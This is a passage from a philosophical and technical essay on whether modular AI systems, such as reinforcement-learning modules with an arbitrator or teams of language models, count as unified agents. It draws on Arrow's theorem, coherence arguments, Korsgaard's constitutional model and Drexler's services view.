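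| | Right, towards the wolf | Left, away from it |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Sum with FindFood's values × 10 | 7.6 | 7.15 |

With comparable rewards, the rabbit goes left, because FindFood prefers going right by only 0.18, while AvoidWolf prefers going left by 1.35. If FindFood's author had used rewards ten times as large, its preference would count for 1.8, and the rabbit would go right, into the wolf. (Simpkins has 0.72 where the table has 0.62, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect either choice.)

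The rabbit's choices are still consistent in the sense that its totals rank the moves. But that ranking reflects a trade-off between food and safety that nobody intended, so passing a consistency test doesn't show that a system's priorities make sense.

One possible repair is to rescale every module's values so that its worst action scores 0 and its best scores 1. With the Q-values from the earlier table, north then totals about 1.37 and west 1.0, whatever scale each programmer used. But this rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If AvoidWolf valued east at 0.2 instead of −1.0, its range of values would shrink, and the gap between north and west would be a larger share of that range. North's total would fall to about 0.83, below west's 1.0, although neither module had changed its values for north or west.

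### An arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that would decide which of the others to obey, but they did not specify how it would work. Simpkins and Isbell supplied a method, Arbi-Q. In the rabbit example, Arbi-Q is the learned arbitrator and LiveLongProsper is its reward. Each module keeps learning from its own reward, even when another module chose the move.

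Because the arbitrator ignores the modules' Q-values, their scale doesn't matter. In the example with the wolf in the middle, Simpkins calculates the arbitrator's values as

$$Q(\text{FindFood}) = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.5$$

$$Q(\text{AvoidWolf}) = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

The 0 is the reward for meeting the wolf on the next step, and the last 0.5 is the reward for another safe step. The arbitrator picks AvoidWolf and the rabbit goes left, no matter how large FindFood's rewards are.

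Simpkins and Isbell say that their design, Arbi-Q, relaxes non-dictatorship if the arbitrator counts as a module, and that by Arrow's theorem the other properties still hold. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because a rule can lack more than one property. But Arbi-Q clearly has scale invariance. It also has unanimity, because if all the modules prefer the same move, the rabbit makes that move whichever module the arbitrator picks.

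Simpkins and Isbell tested the design against GM-Sarsa, Sprague and Ballard's version of adding up Q-values, in the rabbit's five-by-five world. While learning, the rabbit moved at random with a probability that started at 0.4 and fell steadily. Simpkins and Isbell paused learning 100 times, at even intervals, and ran what the system had learned so far for 1,000 episodes. They scored each step with the same points as LiveLongProsper and averaged the scores. They ran the test once with the modules' rewards on similar scales and again with AvoidWolf's rewards multiplied by 10.

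GM-Sarsa and Arbi-Q reached similar scores when the scales matched, but when they didn't, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score while Arbi-Q did as well as before. Arbi-Q also learned equally well when its modules used Q-learning instead of Sarsa, whereas adding up Q-values works properly only with Sarsa. The results are learning curves from one small world, with no figures for how much lower GM-Sarsa scored.

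The scoring also favoured Arbi-Q, which was trained on the measure that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge it, while GM-Sarsa was not. This advantage can't have been very large, since the two methods tied when the scales matched. But it means the experiment couldn't show what happens when someone writes the arbitrator's reward badly. If a safe step without food earned 0.99 instead of 0.5, for example, the arbitrator would gain little by letting FindFood take a risk. A programmer still has to set the trade-off between food and safety correctly, though Arbi-Q puts it in one place where they can see and correct it.

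Showing the arbitrator the full situation also loses some of the benefit of dividing up the problem. An arbitrator that sees the rabbit, the food and the wolf faces 15,625 situations and needs a value for each of two modules in every one, or 31,250 values in all. That is half the 62,500 values that a single learner without modules would need for its four moves, but each module has only 2,500 values to learn. Simpkins and Isbell suggest showing the arbitrator a simplified version of the situation, though they admit that a good simplification may be hard to find.

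### Can a group be consistent without a single goal?

LiveLongProsper gives the rabbit one measure of success. People who argue that any consistent system must behave as if it had such a measure usually cite coherence theorems, which state roughly that a system either acts as if it maximises a utility function or wastes resources. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the system always prefers the outcome with the higher number. If the theorems apply to groups, a market or a swarm that wastes nothing has something like a single goal, even if nobody gave it one.

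*Why Subagents?*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that a group can avoid waste without a utility function. Suppose a committee of two is choosing a pizza and changes its order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two pizzas it already has. Nobody can charge this committee for a series of swaps that ends with the pizza it started with, because every change it accepts is at least as good for both members as what they had.

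The committee keeps whichever pizza it already has, whereas an indifferent committee would swap freely. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Wentworth shows that a committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. The more complicated the pattern of missing preferences, the more members the committee may need.

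His main example is a financial market. Traders accept only deals that leave none of them worse off. Which deals the market as a whole will accept depends on each trader's wealth, which depends on past trades. So two markets with the same traders and prices can behave differently because they have different histories. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning a single imaginary trader whose preferences would explain what the whole market does. On this view, a market can be impossible to exploit and still have no single goal.

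A system can easily be consistent in this way and still choose badly, though. If the rabbit changed its plan only when both modules agreed, it would never go in circles. But in the position from the Q-value table, FindFood and AvoidWolf disagree about every pair of moves, so the rabbit would stick to whatever plan it already had, even if that plan led to the wolf.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, a follow-up from 2023, Wentworth accepts a counterargument to his earlier claim. Members of a committee with gaps in its preferences can often do better by making a deal that fills the gaps. The follow-up again uses pizza, with two people, David and John, who value the toppings like this:

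| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto any swap. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they may never be offered a direct swap from mushroom to pepperoni.

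No utility function fits these preferences. As a pair, David and John have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so a utility function would have to give all three the same number. But both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Before the offers start, John and David could agree that John will stop vetoing anchovy when they have mushroom and David will stop vetoing pepperoni when they have anchovy. Suppose this turns 10% of cases from mushroom into anchovy, and another 10% from anchovy into pepperoni. They then end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Each of them values pepperoni 1 point above mushroom, so each gains 0.1 points on average. If the two promises would apply at different rates, they can decide at random whether each promise is binding, with the odds set so that they still end up with anchovy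 as often as before.

The deal gives the pair a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. The follow-up concludes that sub-agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to keep making such deals until the system acts as if it had a single utility function.

The original committee still never loses anything it had, so the earlier claim that nobody can pump it for money still holds. The reply shows that the committee misses gains it could have had. The argument also depends on the members being able to bind themselves to a deal. FindFood and AvoidWolf can't do this, although a designer or a training process could in effect make the deal for them. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges other gaps. The members plan ahead when they make the deal but then judge each swap only by the pizza in front of them. They also have to agree about which offers are likely,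 or there may be no odds that they both find attractive.

If the argument is broadly right, it gives us reason to expect a group whose members bargain well to look more like one agent over time. Language-model agents can at least propose deals to one another. But most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. *Why Not Subagents?* treats this as a puzzle, because anyone who could arrange the missing deals should be able to profit from them.

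### Compromise between parties with different beliefs

The pizza argument is weakest when the agents disagree about the facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) works out what an efficient compromise requires in that case. In his setup, two parties jointly build a machine to act for them, and they want its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning it can't be made better for either party without making it worse for the other.

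If the parties have the same beliefs, a result by the economist John Harsanyi applies, and the machine should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities with weights that never change. If their beliefs differ, Critch proves that the machine must do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed. If we rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, the new weight of party $j$ after an observation $o$ is

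$$w_j' = \frac{w_j \, P_j(o)}{\sum_k w_k \, P_k(o)}$$

where $P_j(o)$ is the probability that party $j$ gave to the observation.

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and each day one forecasts rain with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. If it rains, each weight is multiplied by that party's probability, giving 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which are then rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25 so that they sum to 1. After a second rainy day the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the third day is dry, the parties' probabilities for that outcome are 0.1 and 0.7, and the weights become about 0.56 and 0.44. The arithmetic is the same as for updating a belief on new evidence, but here the weights determine how much each party's interests count in the machine's choices.

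Critch's cake example shows why two parties would agree that whoever forecasts better should get more of what they want. Alice is 90% sure that a robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

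No fixed weights can produce that policy. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she always gets the cake, whatever its colour. If it is below one-third, Bob always gets it. In between, the robot always splits it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe the better policy as a bet between Alice and Bob that the robot settles. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but they disagree about what it is, so both expect to gain from betting on it.

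This makes it hard to test a system for coherence. A machine that treated two parties equally on Monday and favours one of them nine to one on Wednesday may be carrying out one consistent plan that both parties chose before it started to rain, even though its goals seem to have changed. To tell whether they have, a tester has to compare the machine's choices with a policy for the whole period, instead of checking whether it makes the same trade-off every day.

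The result has limits as a model of real groups. Efficiency doesn't make a compromise fair, since a machine that serves only Alice is also Pareto-optimal. The result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, though they may have a reason to lie about what they believe or want. After two rainy days, the party with a weight of 0.1 would probably want to renegotiate, so the arrangement holds only if the machine keeps to the original terms.

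### Does an agent have to be consistent?

People are agents, yet their choices are often inconsistent. They make resolutions and break them, and their choices depend on how they arrived at a decision as well as on the options. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that human preferences may resemble those of a collection of agents more than those of one agent that maximises a single utility. It speculates that evolution favoured separate subsystems for jobs such as finding food and hiding from predators, partly because a mutation that harms one can leave the other intact. If so, some human inconsistency may be a side effect of this robustness.

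*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* proposes that inconsistency might be useful to an agent because it could guard against the agent tampering with its own measure of success. In the essay's example, Bob thinks of himself both as a vegan and as a good member of his family, and his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whatever he does, he acts against one of these preferences, and his guilt makes that preference more prominent in his mind later. He may donate to an animal charity if he eats the chicken, or make an extra effort to show his family he is grateful if he refuses it.

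Bob's behaviour is more orderly over a month than at dinner, since he later makes up for whatever he neglected. The essay doesn't test its proposal about tampering, but the example shows that a choice that looks inconsistent by itself can be part of a sensible pattern. A reader's comment on the essay describes an opposing pressure. Someone with a hangover has reason to prevent themselves from drinking next time, while the wish to drink doesn't lead them to plan far enough ahead to protect it. Long-term motives should therefore tend to win, although many people keep drinking for years.

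So perfect coherence can't be necessary for agency, unless we are willing to say that people aren't agents. Some coherence probably is necessary. On the functional account, we attribute a goal to a system because the goal explains what it does. We can't explain the rabbit's circuit of meadow, hill and thicket by saying where it wants to be, because it leaves every place as soon as it arrives. Its FindFood, AvoidWolf and FindMate modules explain the circuit easily. Here we have good reason to attribute preferences to the modules, but none to attribute one to the rabbit as a whole.

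A system can make consistent choices without being an agent. The keyword router never contradicts itself, and we could describe a falling stone as consistently preferring to be lower. A system that never changes anything is also consistent, such as a committee whose members veto every proposal. Consistency is better evidence of agency when the system's parts have different goals and the system faces enough varied situations for conflicts between those goals to show.

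Researchers could test a team of language models by giving it the same options several times, in a different order each time. They could also ask the team separately about its reasons and its conclusion, or change the scale one member uses to report its confidence. If the team's decision changes with the order of the votes, then the order explains the decision, and there is no need to suppose that the team wanted that outcome.

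## Weighing the objection that selecting among modules is not agency

The rabbit with a learned arbitrator flees when the wolf comes near, forages when it has gone, and doesn't undo its own moves. Someone can accept all this and still deny that the rabbit itself acts. On their view, FindFood acts on some steps and AvoidWolf on others, and the arbitrator only switches between them. People who object this way may think that nobody in the system makes the decision, that the goals belong to the programmer, that the arbitrator is the real agent, or that the system can do its work without any agent.

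### When the strongest motive wins

In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard contrasts two models of the mind. In the combat model, reason and passion are independent forces that struggle for control. In the constitutional model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs within one system. Appetite proposes something to do, and reason decides whether to do it. She argues that a movement is a person's own action only if it comes from this constitution, and so from the person as a whole, rather than directly from a force within them.

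Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) supports this with a case that *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011) sets out and criticises. Someone wants to do two incompatible things, A and B, and has a principle that favours A. If she sees the principle as just another force that happened to push towards A, she was a "mere passive spectator" at a battle. The choice is hers only if she identifies with the principle. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer 2017) quotes Korsgaard's description of deliberation, in which it is as if there were "something over and above all of your incentives" that is you and chooses among them.

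Most arbitration rules look like combat. The module with the largest Q-value wins or, in W-learning, the one that would lose the most if it weren't obeyed. Adding up the Q-values can send the rabbit north when neither module ranked north first, but that doesn't show that the rabbit decided to go north. Two people pushing a cart from different sides can also move it in a direction that neither chose, without the cart deciding anything. A learned arbitrator is at least separate from the modules, as reason is separate from appetite. But Korsgaard could ask why its preference should count as the rabbit's, and not as a third force that settles the contest.

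She explains what is missing by comparing a person to a state, and Garnett illustrates the comparison with Canada. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, the pundit is expressing a private opinion. If Canada's foreign minister demands it, Canada itself is making the demand, because its constitution authorises the minister to speak for the country. Korsgaard thinks that reason speaks for a person in the same way, because the person's constitution gives it that role and not because it overpowers desire.

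David Velleman raised a related worry in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992). Philosophers commonly explain an action as caused by a desire and a belief together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Velleman objects that a person can disown any such desire, so the desire and the belief don't "add up to the agent's being involved". In *Agency and Alienation*, Jennifer Hornsby describes some of the cases that interest him, including an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, and a person who explains her own behaviour by saying that it was her resentment speaking. The usual explanation fits both cases, yet neither person seems to take part fully in what she does.

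Velleman tries to explain agency without positing an extra, inexplicable agent inside people. He looks for a mental state that plays the agent's role and that the agent can't disown, and he proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Anyone who steps back and asks whether to act on that desire is already looking for a reason, so the desire is still motivating them.

This proposal looks promising for modular systems because it lets a part play the role of the agent. But the rabbit's arbitrator only compares stored numbers, which is not weighing reasons, even though nothing else in the rabbit can overrule it.

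The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks that Velleman's search is a mistake. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and a desire does none of these things, so a desire can be "the agent" only metaphorically. Mele would also say that the addict does participate in her action, though defectively. Hornsby rejects the search too. She imagines Jane, who learns everything about the nerve impulses that lead to an arm's rising. The account Jane learns from never mentions the organism they occur in. Jane can explain how the arm rises, but she can't find anybody raising it, because the account leaves out the person.

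If Hornsby is right, we shouldn't expect to find an agent in the rabbit's tables of values, so failing to find one is no evidence either way about whether the rabbit is an agent. Hornsby can start from the assumption that human beings act because hardly anyone doubts it, but whether the rabbit acts is the question in dispute.

One of Garnett's objections to Korsgaard is that a person can step back from a principle as easily as from a desire. She can ask why she should follow it, find a higher principle, and then question that one too. In practice, people stop reflecting at some point and act on whatever they haven't questioned. Garnett borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she ought to give her child up for adoption but can't bring herself to sign the papers. She hasn't found a new reason or changed her mind about the old ones, but her refusal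 expresses what she cares about most deeply. Garnett asks why we should deny that she is an agent. If she is one, then even human agency doesn't always require a principle of choice.

Other animals also pose a difficulty for the objection. As Garnett summarises Korsgaard's view, instinct simply causes them to act, while people can step back from their desires and choose among them. If agency requires this kind of reflection, a cat stalking a bird isn't an agent, and most people would rather give up the requirement than accept that. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids the problem by distinguishing levels of action, from the goal-directed activity of a spider up to the autonomous acts of self-conscious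 people. Korsgaard's standard may describe the top level. She could reply that an animal's instincts serve as its constitution. But then a constitution doesn't have to involve reflection, and it becomes harder to explain why a learned rule for selecting among modules can't be one.

### What could serve as a constitution

One of Korsgaard's own examples shows how little a constitution might require. Jeremy, a college student, sits down to study but is restless, so he goes for a walk. On the way he sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in to look for it. Before he finds it he meets a friend, who invites him to a bar. The noise gives him a headache, and he goes home before his beer arrives, in too much pain to study. Jeremy always follows his strongest desire and, like the simulated creature that dithered between food and water, gets little done.

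Korsgaard accepts that "do whatever I am most inclined to do" is a principle, because it applies to every case. Jeremy therefore has a constitution, though a bad one. Garnett thinks Korsgaard conflates two kinds of unity. One is having any settled procedure that determines what counts as the whole person's decision. The other is having a procedure that makes the person's aims fit together, and this kind comes in degrees. Garnett also doubts that better principles would have saved the evening. Jeremy might have had good reasons for every change of plan, if the book was a rare present for his father and he was in love with the friend.

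A rabbit that always takes the action with the largest Q-value seems to have a procedure as settled as Jeremy's. One difference is that Jeremy is committed to his principle, while the rabbit only runs its program. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of self-government suggests what commitment might be in a machine. Bratman thinks that certain policies have the authority to represent where a person stands because they organise the person's life over time and specify which desires count as reasons. The person can re-examine and revise these policies. Korsgaard similarly calls good principles "provisionally universal", because someone who adopts one has to be ready to revise it when an unforeseen exception turns up.

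Applied to modular systems, this separates rules that otherwise look alike. An engineer's fixed ranking lasts, but the system can't revise it. In W-learning, each module changes its bid according to its own losses, so no bid responds to how the whole system is doing. Arbi-Q comes closer, because its arbitrator keeps the same values whichever module won last and revises them according to what happens to the rabbit. But it can't revise the reward it learns from, so it can get better at balancing food against safety but can't change what the balance should be.

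Korsgaard doesn't require a central authority. She follows Kant's theory of the state in a section of her book that NonZeroSum reposted on a philosophy forum as *Kant and the Constitutional Model (Christine Korsgaard)*. Suppose that of a hundred people who want to form a state, ninety-eight want a democracy and two want Solomon to rule. The majority can't legitimately settle this by a vote, because the disagreement is about whether votes should settle things. A republican constitution avoids the problem by dividing the work of government among separate offices. The officials act as delegates, and the people rule themselves through the constitution without giving anyone supreme power. Korsgaard holds that the same is true of the mind, and that the unity we get when one part rules another is a "poor earthly substitute".

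So a system with no central chooser might meet her standard more easily than a rabbit whose AvoidWolf module always overrode the others. She also says that once a republic's constitution is in force, it no longer matters that the state had no legitimate way to choose its original ruler. If that is right, it may not matter much that an engineer imposed the arbitration rule on the modules.

We can accept this without accepting Korsgaard's further claim that morally bad actions fail to unify the people who do them. Pauer-Studer replies that people who do evil often plan it carefully and may be thoroughly unified agents. Likewise, a modular system could be unified and still be dangerous or unfair.

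### Goals that someone else wrote

Even a system with a good constitution may get its goals from its designers. Simpkins and Isbell wrote LiveLongProsper to reward eating. If they had penalised eating instead, the arbitrator would have learned just as reliably to keep FindFood from taking control. One could conclude that the goal is theirs and that the rabbit only carries it out.

The usual reply is that people don't choose their first goals either. Hunger and a fear of falling come from evolution, and much else comes from our families. If goals had to start inside the agent, nobody would have any.

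A goal can be someone's own even if another person planned for them to have it. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to take over the family farm, and she grows up wanting to run it. The wish is hers because she now weighs it against other things she wants, can come to doubt it, and would keep it if her parents died or changed their minds. One could argue that hunger differs from the rabbit's goal because evolution has no purposes, so hunger never belonged to anyone but the animal, while the rabbit's goal belonged to a programmer before the rabbit existed. But that difference alone doesn't show that the rabbit's goal isn't its own, since the daughter's wish also began as her parents' plan.

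So how a goal works now seems to matter more than where it came from. This only partly supports the view that the rabbit is an agent. After training, the arbitrator's values continue to guide the rabbit even if the programmer forgets about it or wishes it would do something else. But the rabbit can't doubt its goal, and the programmer can rewrite that goal at any time, which no parent can do with a child's goals. If the programmer rewrote the reward every morning, the best explanation of what the rabbit did each day would include what the programmer wanted that day, and the rabbit would be more like a tool than like the daughter.

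Another reply is to require less of an agent. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, distinguish working out for oneself how to reach a goal from generating one's own goals. They require only the first for what they call functional agency. This is a reasonable definition of one kind of agency, since an employee who finds her own way to do a job that her boss chose is plainly acting. But the employee also has goals that her boss didn't assign, so her case doesn't answer anyone who thinks that an agent must have goals of its own.

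A more radical response is to give the system no written goal. Engineers usually surround a language model with software, called a harness, that starts the work, states the objective, checks the result, and decides when the model should retry or stop. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes replacing part of the harness with an internal drive shaped by what happens to the system. The language model would remain the "ego", which works out how to do things, and the drive would be the "id", which influences whether the system continues, stops or changes what it is doing. Shkolnikov uses Freud's terms only as labels for these functions.

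The paper tests one part of the idea in a virtual Petri dish, where a small controller with at most twenty adjustable numbers steers a body near a moving food source. The controller receives no reward, score or description of what to do, but its limited lifetime runs down twenty times more slowly near food. When that lifetime ends, a slightly altered copy of some surviving controller takes over the same body. Controllers that keep the body near food therefore tend to leave more copies. Shkolnikov ran each condition three times, with 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 lifetimes each time.

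In the first world, a separate hand-written command already pushed the body roughly towards the food. Shkolnikov expected the controllers to learn to steer by their senses, but they settled on a constant backward push. This kept the body too slow to change its heading and, together with the hand-written command, left it just inside the feeding area. A controller that Shkolnikov built by hand to steer by its senses did better, so the population had found an easy trick rather than the best solution.

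Shkolnikov then made the hand-written command rely on out-of-date information, so that a constant push no longer worked. The controllers came to use the local food signal, and the share of time spent in the feeding area rose from 0.034 at the start to between 0.684 and 0.856. In a third world, Shkolnikov reversed left and right in the food sensor halfway through. Controllers that had stopped evolving steered away from the food, while populations that were still evolving developed a new way to use the sensor.

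The first world provides some evidence against the borrowed-goals objection. The advantage of staying near food explains the backward push, which was the opposite of what Shkolnikov, the designer, intended. But Shkolnikov still decided that food would prolong a controller's life. The paper acknowledges that persistence supplies a standard of fitness for the population, and claims only that nobody gave the active controller a task-specific objective. That makes the system's goal less explicit, but not independent of the designer.

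It is also unclear what has the drive. A controller doesn't learn during its lifetime; the population changes because some controllers leave more copies than others. The body outlasts a succession of controllers, but it has no preferences apart from theirs. Shkolnikov defines agency narrowly, as persistent adaptive control without a task-specific objective, in which consequences to the system can select whether behaviour continues or changes. The bodies and their evolving controllers arguably meet this definition. A population of bacteria that evolves resistance to a drug might meet it too, though few people would call the population an agent. Nobody has yet tested the full design, in which a drive of this kind guides a language model.

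### If the arbitrator is the agent

Someone could agree that the rabbit's behaviour serves a real goal but deny that the goal is the rabbit's. The arbitrator is the part that learns from LiveLongProsper, and it picks FindFood or AvoidWolf much as a carpenter picks a chisel or a saw. A carpenter and a toolbox don't together make a second agent. On this view, the arbitrator is the agent, the modules are its tools, and calling the whole system an agent adds nothing.

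The argument is more convincing for Anthropic's Research system, because a lead agent that can plan is much more plausibly an agent than a table of values is.

This objection does not apply when modules are selected without an arbitrator, because there is no other component to which we can attribute the agency. In Humphrys's food-carrying robot, for example, control was settled by comparing the modules' bids, and no module had the whole routine as its goal. The auctions of Chang and colleagues work similarly. A component that only adds up Q-values is hardly a better candidate for the agent, since it has no preferences and we would have to treat the modules, which do, as its tools.

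But someone who accepts both this objection and Korsgaard's can reject every possible design. If the system has an arbitrator, the arbitrator is the real agent, and if it doesn't, the strongest module simply wins. Reasoning that rules out every design probably rules out too much. If Minsky was right that the human mind consists of interacting parts, the same reasoning would show that no person is an agent.

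The example of the foreign minister suggests that a whole can act through a component that is itself an agent, provided the component acts in a role the whole has given it. The minister is an agent with ambitions of her own, yet when she speaks on Canada's behalf, Canada makes the demand. She speaks under rules she can't change by herself, she can lose the job, and her successor inherits the commitments she made.

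We could look for something similar in a team of language models by replacing the lead halfway through a task. If the new lead takes up the plan, keeps the promises made to other agents and follows the same procedure for settling disputes, then the plan, promises and procedure belong to the team at least as much as to any lead. But if the team starts doing whatever the new lead prefers, the lead was probably the agent.

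This test needs care, because a whole can depend heavily on one part without that part being the agent. If we replaced the rabbit's trained arbitrator with an untrained one, the rabbit would lose its balance between food and safety. A person with damage to the front of the brain can lose good judgement too, and we don't conclude that the front of the brain was the agent and the rest of the person its tool. It also matters whether the part does anything outside the whole. The rabbit's arbitrator only manages this rabbit, and its reward depends entirely on what happens to the rabbit, so it is more like an organ. The model that leads a research team may be writing someone else's software at the same moment. It can stop using the specialists and use other tools, as a carpenter can, so the relocation argument is stronger against the team than against the rabbit.

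### Doing without an agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that very capable AI need not be a unified agent. Many services, each performing a bounded task, could together provide the same range of abilities. If Drexler is right, the fact that a modular system does what an agent could do doesn't show that it is an agent.

The idea is easier to assess if we divide what an agent needs into goals, an understanding of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. People normally have all four, but they also get some of them from others. Someone who consults a career coach has goals, knows her situation and acts for herself, but gets help with the plan. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes a treatment supplies both the understanding and the plan, and the patient carries out the plan. A web developer works out how to build a site that someone else wants.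 The executor of a will supplies nearly everything except the goals, which came from the person who died.

AI systems can divide these functions further. In a team of language models, the user supplies the goal, a lead model makes the plan, some specialists gather information and others run the tools. The system can plan well without wanting anything. A person can work out how a burglar would break into her house without wanting to burgle it, and a planning service might do the same for any goal a customer types in. A good plan is therefore poor evidence that the planner has the goal.

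This is a good argument against attributing goals to a component that plans, but it is weaker against the whole system. A publicly traded company also gets its functions from different places. The law and its shareholders give it a goal, its directors plan, and its staff act. List still counts companies as agents. If all four functions are present and connected, the system can be an agent even if an engineer could take them apart.

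The connection between them matters, however. Suppose a user asks for a plan, reads it, picks the next step and asks for another plan. The user holds the goal from one step to the next, so the user is the agent and the services are instruments. Now suppose the system keeps the goal itself, detects when a step has failed and changes the plan, and the user comes back a week later to collect the result. This user is more like the customer of a firm. Many real systems fall between these cases, and users can move towards the second just by checking in less often.

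Another reply is that competition will favour more unified systems. Explaining a situation to each new service takes time, and some information gets lost. A system that has to wait for a person to choose every step will be slower than one that chooses for itself. Companies that need to move quickly therefore have a reason to combine goals, knowledge and planning in one system, even if they could keep them apart.

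The strength of this pressure seems to depend on the task, since teams can outperform a single agent when the task divides easily into parts. Engineers can also replace or inspect a separate part more easily than part of a single large model. In any case, the reply is a prediction about what people will build. If competition led them to replace a team with one large model, they would get a unified agent by removing the parts, which would not show whether the team was an agent.

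### Agents inside agents

Agency may be in several places at once, although all these arguments treat it as being in just one, whether a module, the arbitrator, the user or the whole. We often predict a company's behaviour better by considering what it wants as well as what its departments want, and the same is true of a state and its citizens. Some AI safety researchers call this hierarchical agency and study systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. The two layers can affect each other, for example when a company wants more loyal employees or the employees want a different kind of company.

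These researchers want a mathematical theory in which a company and an employee are the same kind of object, which no one seems to have yet. If a theory treats workers as agents and their firm as a contract between them, we can't use it to ask what the firm believes. There is also some disagreement about what to call the theory they want. "Coalitional" suggests better than "hierarchical" that the same theory applies at every level, because a coalition typically divides into smaller coalitions, which may divide again, while the layers of a hierarchy could do completely different things.

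A game with coins shows that agency at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. Ann and Ben each have a coin and can show heads, show tails, or toss it. Suppose we attribute an aim to a player when some combination of beliefs and desires would make her choice better than all the alternatives. Ann wants the coins to differ, and thinks Ben will guess and match any side she decides to show. Her best choice is to toss the coin, because Ben can't know in advance how it will land. Ben wants the coins to match, and thinks Ann will guess his choice and show the opposite, so tossing is also best for him. Each therefore has an aim that explains the toss.

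Now consider the pair as one decision-maker. It controls both coins, so it has no opponent to outguess. If both players toss, the four results are equally likely, and the value of tossing to the pair is

$$\frac{u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)}{4}$$

where $u(HT)$, for example, is how much the pair would value heads from Ann and tails from Ben. An average can't be greater than the largest number in it. Whatever the pair wanted, it could therefore do at least as well by simply showing one of the four combinations, and no aim would make tossing its single best choice. If both players showed heads instead, we could explain this by supposing that the pair wanted two heads. That explanation would be cheap, because a machine that always showed heads would qualify as well. The test is therefore better at ruling out an aim for the whole than at establishing one.

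Miehling and colleagues are more optimistic about agency in the whole. A system has functional agency, on their definition, if it meets three conditions:

- it can generate actions that move it towards an objective, using information from its environment;
- it can represent how its actions lead to outcomes;
- it can adapt when the relation between actions and outcomes changes, so that it does at least as well as before.

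A thermostat minimally meets the first condition and fails the others. A robotic gripper can meet all three if it models how its grip moves an object and adjusts when a finger becomes less responsive. Miehling and colleagues argue that a group of fairly simple language-model agents can have a higher degree of functional agency than its members, because interactions among the agents, people and the environment can produce abilities such as causal reasoning. The system as a whole would then have a kind of collective agency.

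This position paper draws on mechanisms studied in other fields and calls for a theory of such systems. Its low estimate of what individual models can do dates from 2025, and if newer models reason well about causes by themselves, the group has less to add. But the definition makes the claim easier to check, because we can ask which part of a team meets each condition. If the lead alone can predict what the team's actions will do, the prediction belongs to the lead. But if one agent knows how a database behaves, another knows what the customer needs, and foreseeing a problem takes both, then the team represents an outcome that neither agent could have predicted alone.

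### Conditions that go beyond selection

People who disagree about full agency could still agree that some systems do more than select. They could reasonably ask for four things:

- No module can control the whole except through the rule of arbitration, and the rule takes account of what a choice means for the other modules.
- The rule stays in force when a different module wins, and the system revises it when it produces bad results for the whole.
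- The goal continues to guide the system without help from whoever supplied it, including when the original plan fails.
- The goal doesn't belong only to one component, or to a user, who is using everything else as a tool.

Korsgaard's constitutional model supports the first two conditions, but these conditions don't require the system to reflect on its principles, so they don't exclude animals. The third replaces the demand that a goal have no outside author, a demand people couldn't meet either. The last allows a powerful lead agent, as long as it acts in a role that another agent could take over. Korsgaard might still ask whether such a system can endorse its principles, and Barandiaran and colleagues would ask whether it sustains itself. They could think that the system isn't an agent and still accept that it differs from a railway junction.

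The keyword router fails all four conditions. The rabbit with a learned arbitrator meets the first. It only partly meets the second and third, because it revises its choices between modules but never its reward, and it can't make a new plan. Whether it meets the fourth depends on whether we regard the arbitrator as an organ of the rabbit or as an agent with two tools. A well-run company meets all four. A team of language models usually has most trouble with the second and fourth, because it tends to follow one lead and to disband before it has a reason to change its procedures. It could meet all four, even if a user had set the task, if it passed its plan from one lead to the next and changed how it settled disputes after a bad decision.

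## Testing whether the system as a whole has goals

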